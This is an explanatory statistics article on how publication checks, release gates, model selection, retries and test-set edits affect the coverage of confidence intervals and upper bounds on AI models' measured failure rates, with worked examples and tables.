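The one-sided 95% upper bound computed from A is still valid after a pass, although the proof needs an extra step. The bound is correct unless A is more than 1.645 standard errors too low, so the evaluations with correct bounds fill the whole graph to the right of a vertical line. Because this region isn't symmetric about the origin, the inequality doesn't apply to it directly.

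De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille avoid this problem with a short lemma, whose proof they credit to Fedor Petrov. It divides the evaluations into three groups. Out of 1,000 evaluations, A is within 1.645 standard errors of the truth in 900, too low by more than that in 50, and too high by more than that in 50. The check passes 950 of the 1,000.

The 900 do form a symmetric strip, so the inequality applies to them, and at least 95% of them pass. That is at least 855 of the 950 passes, which leaves at most 95 for the other two groups together. Because the cloud and the pass region are both symmetric, the two groups pass equally often. A is therefore far too low in at most 47.5 of the 950 published evaluations, or 5%, so the upper bound is right in at least 95% of them.

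In the running example, about 44 of the 950 published bounds are too low, so the bound's conditional coverage is about 95.4%. The lemma also holds for lower bounds, and for any confidence level of 50% or more.

Symmetry is essential here. A release gate that publishes only low values of A is not symmetric, which is why the bound's coverage fell to about 90% in the earlier example.

### Is the published estimate still right on average?

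Yes. Any combination of errors is as likely as the same combination with the signs reversed. For example, an evaluation with A at 2.5% and D at 1 point is as probable as one with A at 1.5% and D at −1 point. A symmetric check passes both or rejects both, so the errors in A cancel across the published evaluations, and A averages 2%. This symmetry relies on the normal approximation. Failure counts are slightly skewed when failures are rare, so the cancellation isn't perfect.

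Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, had already found this for economists who compare trends before a treatment. If the trends really are parallel and pass the test, the usual estimate is unbiased and the usual standard errors are too conservative. The later theorem extends the finding about standard errors to a far wider range of estimates and checks.

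An estimate can be right on average without having a reliable interval. Among the 50 rejected evaluations, A still averages 2%, because the results that fail the check are also symmetric around zero. But only about 84% of their intervals contain 2%. The rejected region isn't convex because it has a gap in the middle, where the most accurate estimates tend to be.

### Do data that passed a check still follow the assumed model?

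Strictly speaking, even if the developer's assumptions are true, they no longer hold for the evaluations that pass the check. The statistician Christian Hennig named this the "goodness-of-fit paradox" in 2007, and Shamsudheen and Hennig later renamed it the "misspecification paradox". If the assumptions are true, D should be more than 1.37 points from zero in 5% of all evaluations, but it never is in those that passed. The published evaluations therefore have a different distribution from the one that the assumptions imply, and the usual formula for the interval relies on the implied distribution.

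The philosopher Deborah Mayo does not think this is a problem for well-designed checks. In *All Models Are False*, a section of her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she writes that such checks are designed to be independent of the main question. She draws on the statistician David Cox's idea of using one part of the information in the data to estimate the unknown quantity and another to criticise the model.

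A sequence of passes and failures can be split this way. Suppose the model fails on 42 of the 2,000 test prompts. The developer needs only this count to estimate the failure rate. If the prompts are independent and equally likely to cause a failure, every ordering of the 42 failures is equally probable, so the developer can use the order to check whether failures come in clusters. The developer can set this check to reject 5% of the time whether there are 35 failures or 50. Passing the check is then independent of whether A is too high or too low, so coverage stays at 95%.

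Spanos (2021) formalizes this argument in *Modeling vs. Inference in frequentist statistics* for a large family of models, including the normal and the binomial. In these models, the part of the data that carries the information about the unknown quantity is independent of the part that can reveal a faulty model. He concludes that analysts should treat model checking and inference as separate tasks.

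Spanos also points to the harm of not checking. In one of his examples, 100 observations are correlated with their neighbours, but the analyst assumes they are independent. A test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time then does so 20.7% of the time. This is a strong reason to run checks, but it doesn't show how a pass affects the interval when the assumption is true.

Shamsudheen and Hennig accept that the paradox is harmless when the check and the estimate are independent, and they don't believe it makes every checked analysis invalid. They disagree with Spanos about what statisticians should study. If analysts use a method only when a check passes, Shamsudheen and Hennig want to know how the method performs in those cases.

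Independence is also less common than Mayo's reply suggests. In a review of her book, published in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, Hennig objected that independence does not hold exactly for the vast majority of checks. He concluded that statisticians have to investigate their effect case by case.

The developer's check supports Hennig here, because D contains A and so the two can't be independent. Many of the checks that evaluators would find most useful have the same dependence, since a natural way to test a risk estimate is to compare it with another measurement of the same risk. Mayo's reply covers the check for clusters but not the comparison with replayed prompts.

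De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's theorem is compatible with the paradox. Passing does change the distribution of the data, and A and D remain correlated. But if the assumption is true, the check is symmetric and convex, and the sample is large, the change can only make the interval more likely to contain the truth or leave that probability the same, so there is no need to investigate case by case whether a pass lowers coverage.

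Some of the discouraging results Hennig has in mind come from cases where the assumption is false. He cites a 1978 study by Easterling and Anderson, who simulated data, tested whether they looked normal, and examined a standard test on the samples that passed. According to Shamsudheen and Hennig's summary, the test behaved reasonably well when the data really were normal, as expected from Spanos's argument. When the data came from a skewed distribution, the results no longer resembled what the test's theory requires.

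Independence still has the advantage of keeping coverage at exactly the stated level. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) proposes checks based on resampling the data and shows that, in large samples, a correct pass has no effect on the error rates of later tests. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille discuss an estimator by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess whose intervals are, under some assumptions, exact after a test for parallel trends. Its designers consider this an advantage over rival estimators. The theorem limits that advantage, because when trends are parallel, the rivals' intervals also reach their stated coverage after a pass and are at worst wider than necessary.

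## How conservative is the interval after a pass?

The interval is usually only slightly conservative after a pass. In the running example, a 95% interval published after a pass contains the true rate about 95.6% of the time, and the one-sided upper bound holds about 95.4% of the time. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's theorem shows that coverage is at least 95% when the assumption is true, but not how far above 95% it is. They described inference after a pass as "possibly conservative" in 2024 and as "typically conservative" in their April 2026 revision, *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?*

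For a single check, the surplus depends on the check's cut-off and on ρ, the correlation between the sampling errors of the estimate and of the check. With a 95% interval and a 5% check,

conditional coverage = P(|Z1| ≤ 1.96 and |Z2| ≤ 1.96) / 0.95

Here Z1 is the error in A and Z2 is the difference D, each divided by its standard error, and 0.95 is the share of evaluations that pass. The table gives the result and the coverage of the upper bound for several correlations. The last column compares the actual spread of the published estimates with the standard error the developer reports.

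| ρ | Coverage of 95% interval | Coverage of 95% upper bound | Actual spread as a share of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95.3% | 95.2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 97.9% | 96.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 97.4% | 87% |

Coverage barely changes until the correlation is high. When ρ is 1, the estimate and the check have the same error, so the interval contains the true value in every evaluation that passes. The upper bound can still be too low, because it fails when A is more than 1.645 standard errors too low, and the check allows errors of up to 1.96 standard errors. A is too low by an amount between these two limits in 25 of every 1,000 evaluations, or 2.6% of the 950 that pass.

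*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth 2020) reports that 96% of intervals contain the true effect after a pass in a simple economic study with three periods, where treatment begins after the second. The estimated effect is the change in the gap between the treated and untreated groups from the second period to the third. The check looks at the change in that gap from the first period to the second. Both use the second period's gap, so an error there affects both. All three gaps are equally noisy, so ρ is 0.5. The table's 95.7% is the same result with one more digit. In a million simulated data sets for his 2018 paper, Roth found that 4.3% of intervals missed the true effect after a pass of this kind.

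### Where the surplus comes from

Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation*, split the estimate's error into two parts:

Z1 = ρ × Z2 + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

The first part moves with the check statistic, and the second, ε, is unrelated to it. Publishing only after a pass removes the evaluations with the largest values of Z2 and leaves ε as it was. Z2 has a variance of 1 across all evaluations, but only 0.759 across those in which it lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The variance of Z1 after a pass is therefore

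(1 − ρ²) + 0.759ρ² = 1 − 0.241ρ²

A single 5% check can thus remove at most 24% of the variance, and only when ρ is 1. The reduction scales with ρ², so at a correlation of 0.5 the check removes just 6%. Roth proves that no convex check can increase the variance of the estimates that pass.

The usual standard error ignores this reduction in variance, so the intervals keep their full width even though the published estimates lie closer to the truth than the standard error implies. In Roth's 2018 simulation, the average standard error after one check was 0.127 and the actual spread of the estimates was 0.123, as the formula predicts. At high correlations, the smaller variance explains only part of the extra coverage. When ρ is 1, coverage would be about 97.6% if the published estimates still followed a normal distribution, but it is 100% because the check also cuts off the tails.

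In the running example, ρ is 0.45, so ρ² is 0.2. The variance of A falls by 4.8% after a pass, and its typical error falls from 0.313 to 0.305 percentage points. An interval with exactly 95% coverage after a pass would extend about 0.60 points on either side of A instead of 0.61. With A at 2.1%, both intervals run from 1.5% to 2.7% after rounding.

### How the sample sizes determine ρ

When the two failure rates are equal, each squared standard error is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. The correlation in the example then depends only on the two sample sizes:

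ρ² = replayed prompts / (test prompts + replayed prompts)

With 500 replayed prompts and 2,000 test prompts, this is 500/2,500, or 0.2. If the developer had only 100 replayed prompts, ρ would be 0.22 and coverage 95.1%. Nearly all the random variation in D would then come from B, so the check's result would depend little on the error in A. The check would also be weak, since D could reach 2.8 points without a rejection. A negligible surplus in coverage therefore doesn't show that a check is well designed.

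Larger comparison samples have the opposite effect. With 2,000 replayed prompts, ρ is 0.71 and coverage is 96.5%. With 8,000, ρ is 0.89 and coverage is 97.8%. But a developer with 8,000 replayed prompts has little reason to report A, because B would have half of A's standard error and wouldn't depend on test prompts resembling real ones.

Sarfati and Vilfort measured the same relationship in a real experiment by Kaur and colleagues, who hired 408 low-income workers in rural India to make leaf plates and paid some of them part of their wages early to see whether they would produce more. To check the random assignment, Kaur and colleagues compared the two groups' ages, debts and other characteristics from before the payment. Differences in these characteristics explained 8.2% of the sampling variance of the estimated effect. A single 5% check that explained the same share would have a ρ of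 0.29, and coverage after a pass would be 95.2%. Sarfati and Vilfort find the low share reassuring, and expect larger shares in weaker designs or where the characteristics strongly predict the outcome.

### When coverage is exactly 95%

When ρ is zero, coverage after a pass is exactly 95%. The simplest way to make ρ zero is to use separate data for the estimate and the check. The developer could compute A from 1,000 of the test prompts and compare the other 1,000 with the replayed prompts, so that the check would be independent of the error in A. But A's standard error would rise from 0.31 to 0.44 points. This would make the interval about 40% wider, which is not worth doing to remove an excess of 2% or 3% of its width. Separate data makes more sense when the check needs it anyway, as when people re-grade a set of responses from outside the test to see how often the automated grader is wrong.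 The resampling checks in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* don't need a split, because in large samples they are independent of the estimate even when both use the same data.

Coverage is also exact if the developer reports an efficient estimate, meaning the most precise one available when the assumption is true. For example, in a standard version of the check that the economist Jerry Hausman proposed in 1978, the analyst compares an efficient estimate, which is right only if the assumption holds, with a less precise one that is right either way. If the two are close, the analyst reports the efficient one.

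A is not efficient, because it ignores the replayed prompts. If both kinds of prompt have the same failure rate, the developer can get a more precise estimate by pooling them. With 42 failures in 2,000 test prompts and 13 in 500 replayed prompts, the pooled rate is 55 in 2,500, or 2.2%, with a standard error of 0.28 points. A chance excess of failures among the test prompts raises both the pooled rate and D, while an excess among the replayed prompts raises the pooled rate but lowers D. When every prompt counts equally, these effects cancel, so the pooled rate is uncorrelated with the check.

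Sarfati and Vilfort prove that this holds for efficient estimates in general, provided the check statistic averages zero whenever the assumption is true. If the estimate's error were correlated with the check statistic, subtracting a suitable multiple of that statistic would give a more precise estimate, so the original would not have been efficient. They use this argument to develop a method for recovering lost precision. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point to earlier work on nested linear models, where a test decides whether a simpler model is adequate. In that setting, the simpler model's estimate is independent of the test in large samples, so coverage after a pass is exact if the simpler model is true.

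An interval that has exact coverage when its assumption holds can still have low coverage when the assumption is false. Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2017), in *Conditional assessment of the impact of a Hausman pretest on confidence intervals*, studied a two-stage procedure in which analysts report an efficient interval after a pass and a more robust one after a failure. In data on air fares, the procedure's coverage could fall to 19%, but only if one unknown quantity had a value that the data strongly contradict. With plausible values, the worst-case coverage was about 90%.

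### Stricter checks and more of them

Narrowing the range of D that passes makes a check stricter and raises the surplus, because the published evaluations then have smaller values of Z2. With ρ at 0.45, coverage is 95.2% after a check that rejects 1% of valid evaluations, 96.3% after one that rejects 20%, and 96.9% after one that rejects half. Coverage would rise no higher than 97.2% even if the developer published only when A and B were almost identical, because four-fifths of A's variance is unrelated to D.

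Adding checks has a similar effect if they are correlated with the estimate. In his 2018 simulation, Roth required up to eight earlier periods to show no significant difference in trends. The share of intervals that missed the true value fell from 4.3% with one check to 3.2% with four and 2.6% with eight. The actual spread of the estimates fell from 0.123 to 0.111, while the average standard error stayed at 0.127. With eight checks, the variance was about 24% lower than with none. A single 5% check achieves that reduction only when ρ is 1.

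Each of Roth's checks has a correlation of only 0.5 with the estimate, but their combined effect is large because they all use the same reference period. A large error in that period pushes every check statistic in the same direction, and the study fails if any one crosses its cut-off.

The same applies when the developer has several sets of replayed prompts. Suppose the developer compares A separately with four sets of 500, each from a different product. If every true rate is 2%, coverage after passing all four checks is about 96.9%, but about 18% of evaluations fail at least one check even though nothing is wrong with them. A single comparison with all 2,000 replayed prompts would give nearly the same coverage, 96.5%, and would reject only 5% of evaluations.

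### The sound evaluations that go unpublished

Checks also reject some sound evaluations, and this second drawback can be much larger than the first. A single check at the 5% level rejects one sound evaluation in 20. If a developer runs ten independent checks at that level, a sound evaluation passes all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of sound evaluations go unpublished.

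The share of valid results withheld doesn't depend on ρ. Ten independent checks that are unrelated to A leave the coverage of its interval at exactly 95% but still withhold 40% of valid results. If the checks overlap, they tend to fail together and withhold fewer. A developer who repeated the whole evaluation with fresh prompts until all ten independent checks passed would need 1.7 attempts on average.

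The usual remedy is to make each check more lenient. For example, ten independent checks at the 0.5% level together reject about 5% of valid evaluations. The theorem doesn't require this adjustment, which reduces false alarms but also makes each check less likely to catch a real problem.

### Is the surplus a practical concern?

For a single check like the developer's, the interval is only slightly conservative. After a pass, A is about as accurate as an unselected estimate from 2,100 prompts would be, but its interval is as wide as one for 2,000 prompts. The upper bound is 2.6% with or without a correction.

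Other errors in the interval can easily be larger than this surplus coverage. Bowyer and colleagues found a shortfall of 2.5 points with 100 questions, about four times the size of the surplus. The surplus would also disappear if the deployment and test rates, which are assumed to be equal, differed by just 0.07 points. The published intervals would then contain the deployment rate only about 95% of the time, and any larger gap would push coverage below that.

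The surplus is worth correcting mainly when ρ is above about 0.7 or when many checks share data with the estimate. In those cases the developer usually has enough comparison data to report a more precise number. With many checks, though, the main practical problem is how many sound evaluations go unreported because they fail a check.

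## Which kinds of check break the guarantee?

Some checks lower the coverage of the published interval even when every assumption behind the risk estimate is true. Release gates lower it most, because they select the results that look safest by chance. One-sided checks can also lower it, though usually much less. How far any rule can lower coverage depends on how many valid evaluations pass.

### A limit that holds for every check

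No rule for deciding what to publish can let through more misses than there are in the first place. For an interval that misses the true rate with probability α, this means that

P(miss | pass) = P(miss and pass) / P(pass) ≤ α / P(pass)

This inequality holds even in small samples, for pass regions of any shape, and however strongly the check depends on the estimate. It requires only that the interval misses the true value at most a fraction α of the time, counting both published and unpublished results.

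A check that 5% of evaluations fail can therefore raise a 5% miss rate to at most 5.3%. A check that half of evaluations pass can raise it to 10%, as in the earlier counts, and one that a fifth pass can raise it to 25%. If only 5% pass, the limit is 100%, so every published interval could be wrong.

For a single 5% check, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's theorem thus adds little to this simple argument, raising the minimum coverage only from 94.7% to 95%. The theorem matters more to a developer who runs ten independent 5% checks, because only about 60% of valid evaluations pass all ten. Under the simple argument alone, up to 8.4% of the published intervals could then be wrong.

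To use the inequality, the developer has to know P(pass). For a specification check, P(pass) is one minus the check's level. For a release gate, P(pass) depends on the true risk, which is what the developer is trying to measure.

### Checks that look in one direction

A developer who worries mainly about safety might reject only when deployment looks worse than the test, that is, when D is below −1.15 points (1.645 standard errors). Like the two-sided check, this one rejects 5% of valid evaluations.

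The upper bound is too low in 50 of 1,000 evaluations. A is also low in those 50, which lowers D, so the check rejects about 11 of them. The other 39 are among the 950 evaluations that pass, so the bound's coverage is 95.9%, compared with 95.4% under the two-sided check.

The reverse check rejects only when the test looks worse than deployment. A developer could adopt this rule unintentionally by investigating only results that make the model look bad. The check rejects almost none of the 50 evaluations whose bound is too low, so the bound's coverage falls to 94.7%, about the lowest that a 5% check can produce.

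A stricter check makes the loss larger. Suppose the developer published A only when it was no higher than B. Half of valid evaluations would pass, and the upper bound would be too low in 8.4% of them.

The two-sided 95% interval keeps its guarantee after either of these 5% checks, with coverage of about 95.4% in the example. The lemma that extends the theorem to upper bounds combines a symmetric region with a one-sided one, and its proof also holds when the check is the one-sided region. A two-sided interval therefore keeps its coverage after a one-sided check on a single statistic, provided at least half of valid evaluations pass.

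The direction of the check does affect which errors are published. After the reverse check, about 25 of the 950 published intervals lie entirely below the true rate and 19 lie entirely above it. After the safety-minded check, about 19 lie below and 25 above. The difference matters to anyone who uses the top of the interval as a worst case.

### Release gates

A release gate stops the lowest values of A last. Those are the values whose upper bound is too low, so the gate produces the highest miss rate the inequality allows.

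The earlier example used a 2% gate and a model with a true failure rate of 2%. The table extends it to looser and stricter gates, keeping the same model and a standard error of 0.31 points for A.

| Highest A that the gate lets through | Share of evaluations that pass | Coverage of the 95% upper bound | Average published A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.51% | 95% | 94.7% | 1.97% |
| 2.31% | 84% | 94.1% | 1.91% |
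| 2.00% | 50% | 90% | 1.75% |
| 1.69% | 16% | 68% | 1.52% |
| 1.49% | 5% | 0% | 1.35% |

In the last row, the true risk is 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. The upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors to A, so no A that passes can give a bound above 2%. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* studies the same kind of cut-off and calculates that results which pass the cut-off by chance alone are on average 2.06 standard errors from the truth, which is 0.65 percentage points for the invented model.

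Under the ordinary policy in the last row, a developer releases a model only if its 95% upper bound is 2% or lower, so A has to be 1.49% or lower. This works well for deciding on releases, because a model with a true risk of 2% or more passes at most 5% of the time. But whenever a model with a true risk above 2% passes, its published bound is wrong, so the rule can be a poor guide to how risky a released model is.

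This makes gates the most serious case in practice. The public mostly sees figures for models that developers chose to release, and a gate's effect on those figures is worst for the riskiest models. The developer can't determine how large the effect is, because that would require knowing the true risk.

A larger test helps only partly. If the true risk equals the threshold, half of evaluations pass regardless of the number of prompts, and the reported bound's coverage stays at 90%. But with more prompts, the errors are smaller in absolute terms, and models well above the threshold rarely pass. With 8,000 prompts, the invented model would pass the 1.49% gate about once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 20.

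xAI's 2025 safety framework contained gates of this kind. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, quotes two of its criteria for deployment. One was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and the other was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark. A model with a true answer rate of exactly 1 in 20 would be in the same position as the invented model at the 2% gate.

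The commentary also objects that xAI played down the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 because the company intended the model for coding, although the criterion makes no exception for a model's purpose. If a developer makes exceptions case by case, nobody can calculate a model's probability of passing, even if its true risk is known.

A two-sided interval again maintains its coverage better until fewer than half of evaluations pass. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) finds the same pattern in studies that researchers report only when the effect is significantly different from zero. Coverage falls short of the stated level if the chance of a significant result is 50% or less, and can exceed it if the true effect is slightly larger. For the invented model and the 2% gate, the interval's coverage is still 95%, but whenever it misses the true risk, the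 whole interval lies below it.

### Picking the best of several models

Developers often choose among several versions of a model, which acts as a gate whose threshold depends on the other versions' results. Suppose the invented developer has five versions, each with a true failure rate of 2%, tests each on its own 2,000 prompts and reports the lowest A. Each version has a one-in-five chance of being reported, so the inequality limits the upper bound's miss rate to 25%. The actual miss rate is 22.6%, and the reported A averages 1.64%. If the developer tested all five versions on the same prompts, their errors would tend to be correlated and the effect would be smaller.

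*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. The top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, which the researchers adjusted to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment.

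Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They point out that private test questions would not remove the problem, because it comes from random variation and not from models having seen the questions.

Selection does little harm when one candidate is so far ahead that it nearly always wins, just as a check does little harm when nearly everything passes. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than all the others. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 85% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when the best candidate won and 0% when another won by luck.

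Neufeld and colleagues also tried a Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval to allow for the number of candidates. Overall coverage rose to 98%, but it was still only 81% when the wrong candidate won. They conclude that coverage should hold separately for whichever candidate the analyst selects, because otherwise the interval is least reliable when the choice was a mistake. They acknowledge that statisticians disagree about this, and that the stricter goal can make it almost impossible to detect anything.

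A developer could defend the weaker goal for a release gate by counting all evaluations, including those that fail the gate. If each model gets one attempt, at most 5% of evaluations end with a published upper bound that is too low. That may satisfy a regulator overseeing many developers, but it is less useful to someone about to deploy one released model, who never sees the failed evaluations.

Screening out weak candidates breaks the guarantee, just as picking a single winner does. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, consider an engineer who narrows a list of language-model configurations and then uses the same data to estimate properties such as their response times. In this case, the usual confidence bands are too optimistic.

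### When the winner's curse protects

The same bias can make one kind of decision safer. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who picks the best-scoring of several models, trains an update of it, and has to decide whether the update is better. The standard advice is to test both models on new questions. If the developer reuses the old model's scores instead, only the update has to answer, so 256 new answers give 256 comparisons rather than 128.

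The old model won partly by luck, and in Chen and Li's experiments its score was 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average. The update has to beat that inflated score, so the comparison tended to understate the update's gain, by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average. Chen and Li prove that an exact test on the reused scores has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than the old model, whichever model won and however similar the models' mistakes are.

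In a trial on classifying bank customers' questions, a procedure that can add new test questions to reused ones approved 22 of 24 updates trained on balanced data and none of the 24 whose training was designed to make the model forget or overfit. At the same budget, a test on new questions alone approved 21 of the first group and none of the second, so the trial doesn't show that reuse leads to better decisions.

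The proof requires the developer to fix how each update will be trained before seeing the scores. It covers only a single update, so errors can still accumulate over a series. The protection also applies only to the comparison. The winner's measured failure rate is still too low, and a developer who publishes it as the model's risk understates that risk by the full amount of the winner's curse.

### Checks that pass by rejecting

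Some checks require evidence that something is present, so an evaluation passes when the statistic is large. The best-known example comes from instrumental-variable studies, in which economists estimate the effect of a treatment using an instrument, a variable that influences who receives the treatment. In a 1993 study of schooling and wages, the economist David Card used whether men had grown up near a college as the instrument. The method is unreliable if the instrument barely affects the treatment, so researchers measure its strength with an F-statistic and usually require a value above 10.

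*Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models* (Bi, Kang and Taylor, 2020) cites a survey of medical journals in which 75 of 81 instrumental-variable papers had checked instrument strength. The theorem doesn't apply to this check for two reasons. The pass region is everything outside a zone around zero, so it is symmetric but not convex. The check statistic also isn't centred on zero when the assumption is true, because the assumption is that the instrument has a real effect on the treatment.

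In simulations with 1,000 people and ten fairly weak instruments, Bi and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval could contain the true effect as little as 20% of the time in studies that passed the check. Coverage got closer to 95% as more studies passed. By the inequality, coverage could fall from 95% to 20% only if at most 6% of studies passed. Weak instruments can also make the interval unreliable without any check, so selection may not be the only cause of the low coverage.

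They then reanalysed Card's data. He estimated that a year of schooling raises log hourly wages by 0.132 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.239, p = 0.016). After they adjusted for the requirement that the F-statistic exceed 10, the interval widened to −0.094 to 0.357 and the p-value rose to 0.602, so the effect was no longer statistically significant.

This is a large change, given that Card's instrument passed the check with an F-statistic of 13.3. If the instrument were as strong as it looked, about 69% of samples would pass, and the inequality would limit the miss rate to about 7%. But the instrument may have been much weaker and passed by luck, and the corrected interval has to allow for that. Bi and colleagues also add random noise to the F-test to make their method work, so the check they correct for is not exactly the one Card ran. Their result is evidence that the ordinary interval may miss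 the true effect more often than its stated error rate, but it is weaker evidence that schooling has no effect on wages.

AI developers can create the same problem when they check that a test can find failures. Suppose the invented developer also tests a deliberately flawed model, with a true failure rate of 3%, on another 2,000 prompts, and publishes A only if the flawed model's measured failure rate is significantly higher than A. About 53% of evaluations would pass. The check is more likely to pass when A is low, so the upper bound's coverage falls to about 91%. If the developer judged the flawed model's failure rate without comparing it with A, the check would be independent of A and would not reduce coverage.

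### Trying again after a failure

Repeating an evaluation until it passes does not reduce coverage if the check is symmetric and convex, the assumption is true, and each attempt uses entirely new prompts. Under these conditions, results from the attempt that finally passes have the same distribution as results from an attempt that passes the first time. The invented developer's interval would still contain the true rate 95.6% of the time.

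Retries are more harmful if the developer keeps the old data. Suppose that after a failed check the developer doubles both samples and reruns the check on all the data collected. About two-thirds of the failed evaluations would now pass, but their intervals would contain the true rate only about 93% of the time, because the data still include the unusual first batch. These evaluations are few, so coverage among all published intervals would still be about 95.5%.

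Retries remove the one guarantee a release gate still had, that at most 5% of evaluations end with a wrong published bound, because it applies only to single attempts. A model with a true risk of 2% passes the 1.49% gate on 5% of attempts. With 14 attempts, it would be more likely than not to pass at least once, and every bound published for it would be too low. A developer who reports only the successful attempt should therefore say how many attempts were made.

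A developer may also change the model after it fails a check. Testing the new version on new prompts is another evaluation. But if the developer reuses the same 2,000 prompts, the interval may no longer be valid even before selection, in which case the inequality guarantees nothing. In an extreme case, the developer could train the model on the 42 prompts it failed, which might reduce A to zero while hardly changing the failure rate on other prompts.

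Automated tuning routinely does a milder version of this. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study programs that try many prompts or configurations on benchmark questions and keep the best. They distinguish between how well the winner did on those questions and how well the whole tuning procedure would do on new ones. In their experiments, the winner's score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change conclusions about whether tuning had helped. Chen and Li's guarantee can fail for a similar reason. In an example they give, it fails because the choice of update depended on scores that the developer later reused.

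Editing the test set can be just as selective. Suppose A comes out at 2.9% and B at 1.2%, so the check fails. The developer reads the 58 test prompts that produced failures, decides that ten were unrealistic and deletes them. A drops to 2.4% and the check passes. The ten prompts may well have been unrealistic, but the developer looked for flaws only among the failures, so the edit could only lower A. Reviewing a random sample of prompts without seeing the model's answers would avoid this.

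### Very rare failures

When a test finds only a few failures, a developer can replace the normal approximation with an exact binomial bound, which is the highest failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur at least 5% of the time. With no failures in 2,000 prompts, the bound is 0.15%. If the prompts are independent, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time for any true rate and any number of prompts, which is all the inequality requires.

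Even an exact bound can lose its guarantee when publication depends on passing a check. If a developer publishes only when the test finds no failures, the published bound is always 0.15%, which is too low for any model whose true failure rate is higher. A model that fails on 0.2% of prompts would pass about 2% of the time, and every bound published for it would be too low.

The check can also reject valid evaluations more often than intended. Suppose the true rate is 0.2% for both kinds of prompt, so the developer expects four failures in the 2,000 test prompts and one in the 500 replayed prompts. Often no replayed prompt fails. B's standard error is then zero by the usual formula, and the check rejects if four or more test prompts failed. This case alone makes the "5%" check reject about 21% of valid evaluations. The check almost never rejects because A is too low. So although it looks symmetric,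 it behaves like the reverse check, and the inequality's limit rises from 5.3% to 6.3%.

Comparisons between two models have a similar weakness. Chen and Li describe a case in which an old and a new model give different results on only three questions. A test using the normal approximation would approve the new model if it wins all three. If the models are equally good, this happens 12.5% of the time, so the false-approval rate in this case is 12.5% instead of 5%. The exact test never approves an update when only three results differ.

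For the check on replayed prompts, the developer can use Fisher's exact test, which compares two failure rates without a normal approximation. At least 95% of valid evaluations pass this test, however rare failures are. Combined with an exact upper bound, it keeps the miss rate after a pass at or below 5.3%.

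## What happens if the assumption is false and the check passes anyway?

If the assumption is false, the published estimate is biased even when the check passes. Publishing only after a pass can make the bias somewhat larger or smaller, depending on how the errors of the estimate and the check are related, but most of the bias remains. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's theorem does not apply here, because it requires the assumption to be true.

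### How a pass changes the bias

Part of the estimate's error moves with the check statistic, and ρ measures how closely. If keeping only the passes shifts the average check statistic by some amount, it shifts the average estimate by ρ times that amount. With the estimate and the check each measured in its own standard errors,

bias after a pass = b₁ + ρ × (m − b₂)

Here b₁ is the estimate's bias over all evaluations, b₂ is the average check statistic over all evaluations, and m is the average check statistic among those that pass. Roth derives a version of this formula that holds for any number of checks and pass regions of any shape, as long as the errors are jointly normal.

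If the assumption is true, b₁ and b₂ are both zero, and a symmetric check also makes m zero. If the assumption is false, b₂ is usually not zero. If b₂ is −2, for example, the check mostly rejects evaluations with very negative statistics, so m is between −2 and 0, and the term in brackets is positive.

If ρ is positive, this pushes the estimate up, which increases the bias if the estimate was already too high and tends to reduce it if the estimate was too low. So when ρ is positive, a pass increases the bias if b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs and tends to reduce it if they have the same sign. A negative ρ reverses this, and if ρ is zero, the bias doesn't change.

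### When a pass makes the bias larger

The signs are opposite in the three-period study that Roth uses, where ρ is 0.5. The estimate is the gap between treated and untreated people in the third period minus the gap in the second, and the check statistic is the gap in the first period minus the gap in the second.

Now suppose that the treatment does nothing, but the gap widens by two standard errors every period anyway. The estimate is then 2 too high on average, and the check statistic averages −2. The check passes whenever its statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which happens about half the time. Among those passes the statistic averages −1.18, so the bias is

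2 + 0.5 × (−1.18 + 2) = 2.41

The extra 0.41 comes from error in the second period's gap. The widening is hard to see when noise makes the first gap too high or the second too low. Both gaps are equally noisy, so in the studies that pass, the first is on average 0.41 too high and the second 0.41 too low. The error in the first gap doesn't affect the estimate, but the error in the second makes the later increase look bigger.

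The table gives results for several rates of widening. One column shows both the share of studies that pass and the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval across all studies, because the two happen to be equal in this symmetrical design.

| Widening per period, in standard errors | Share that pass, and coverage across all studies | Average bias after a pass | Coverage after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
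| 0 | 95% | 0 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 83% | 1.15 | 80% |
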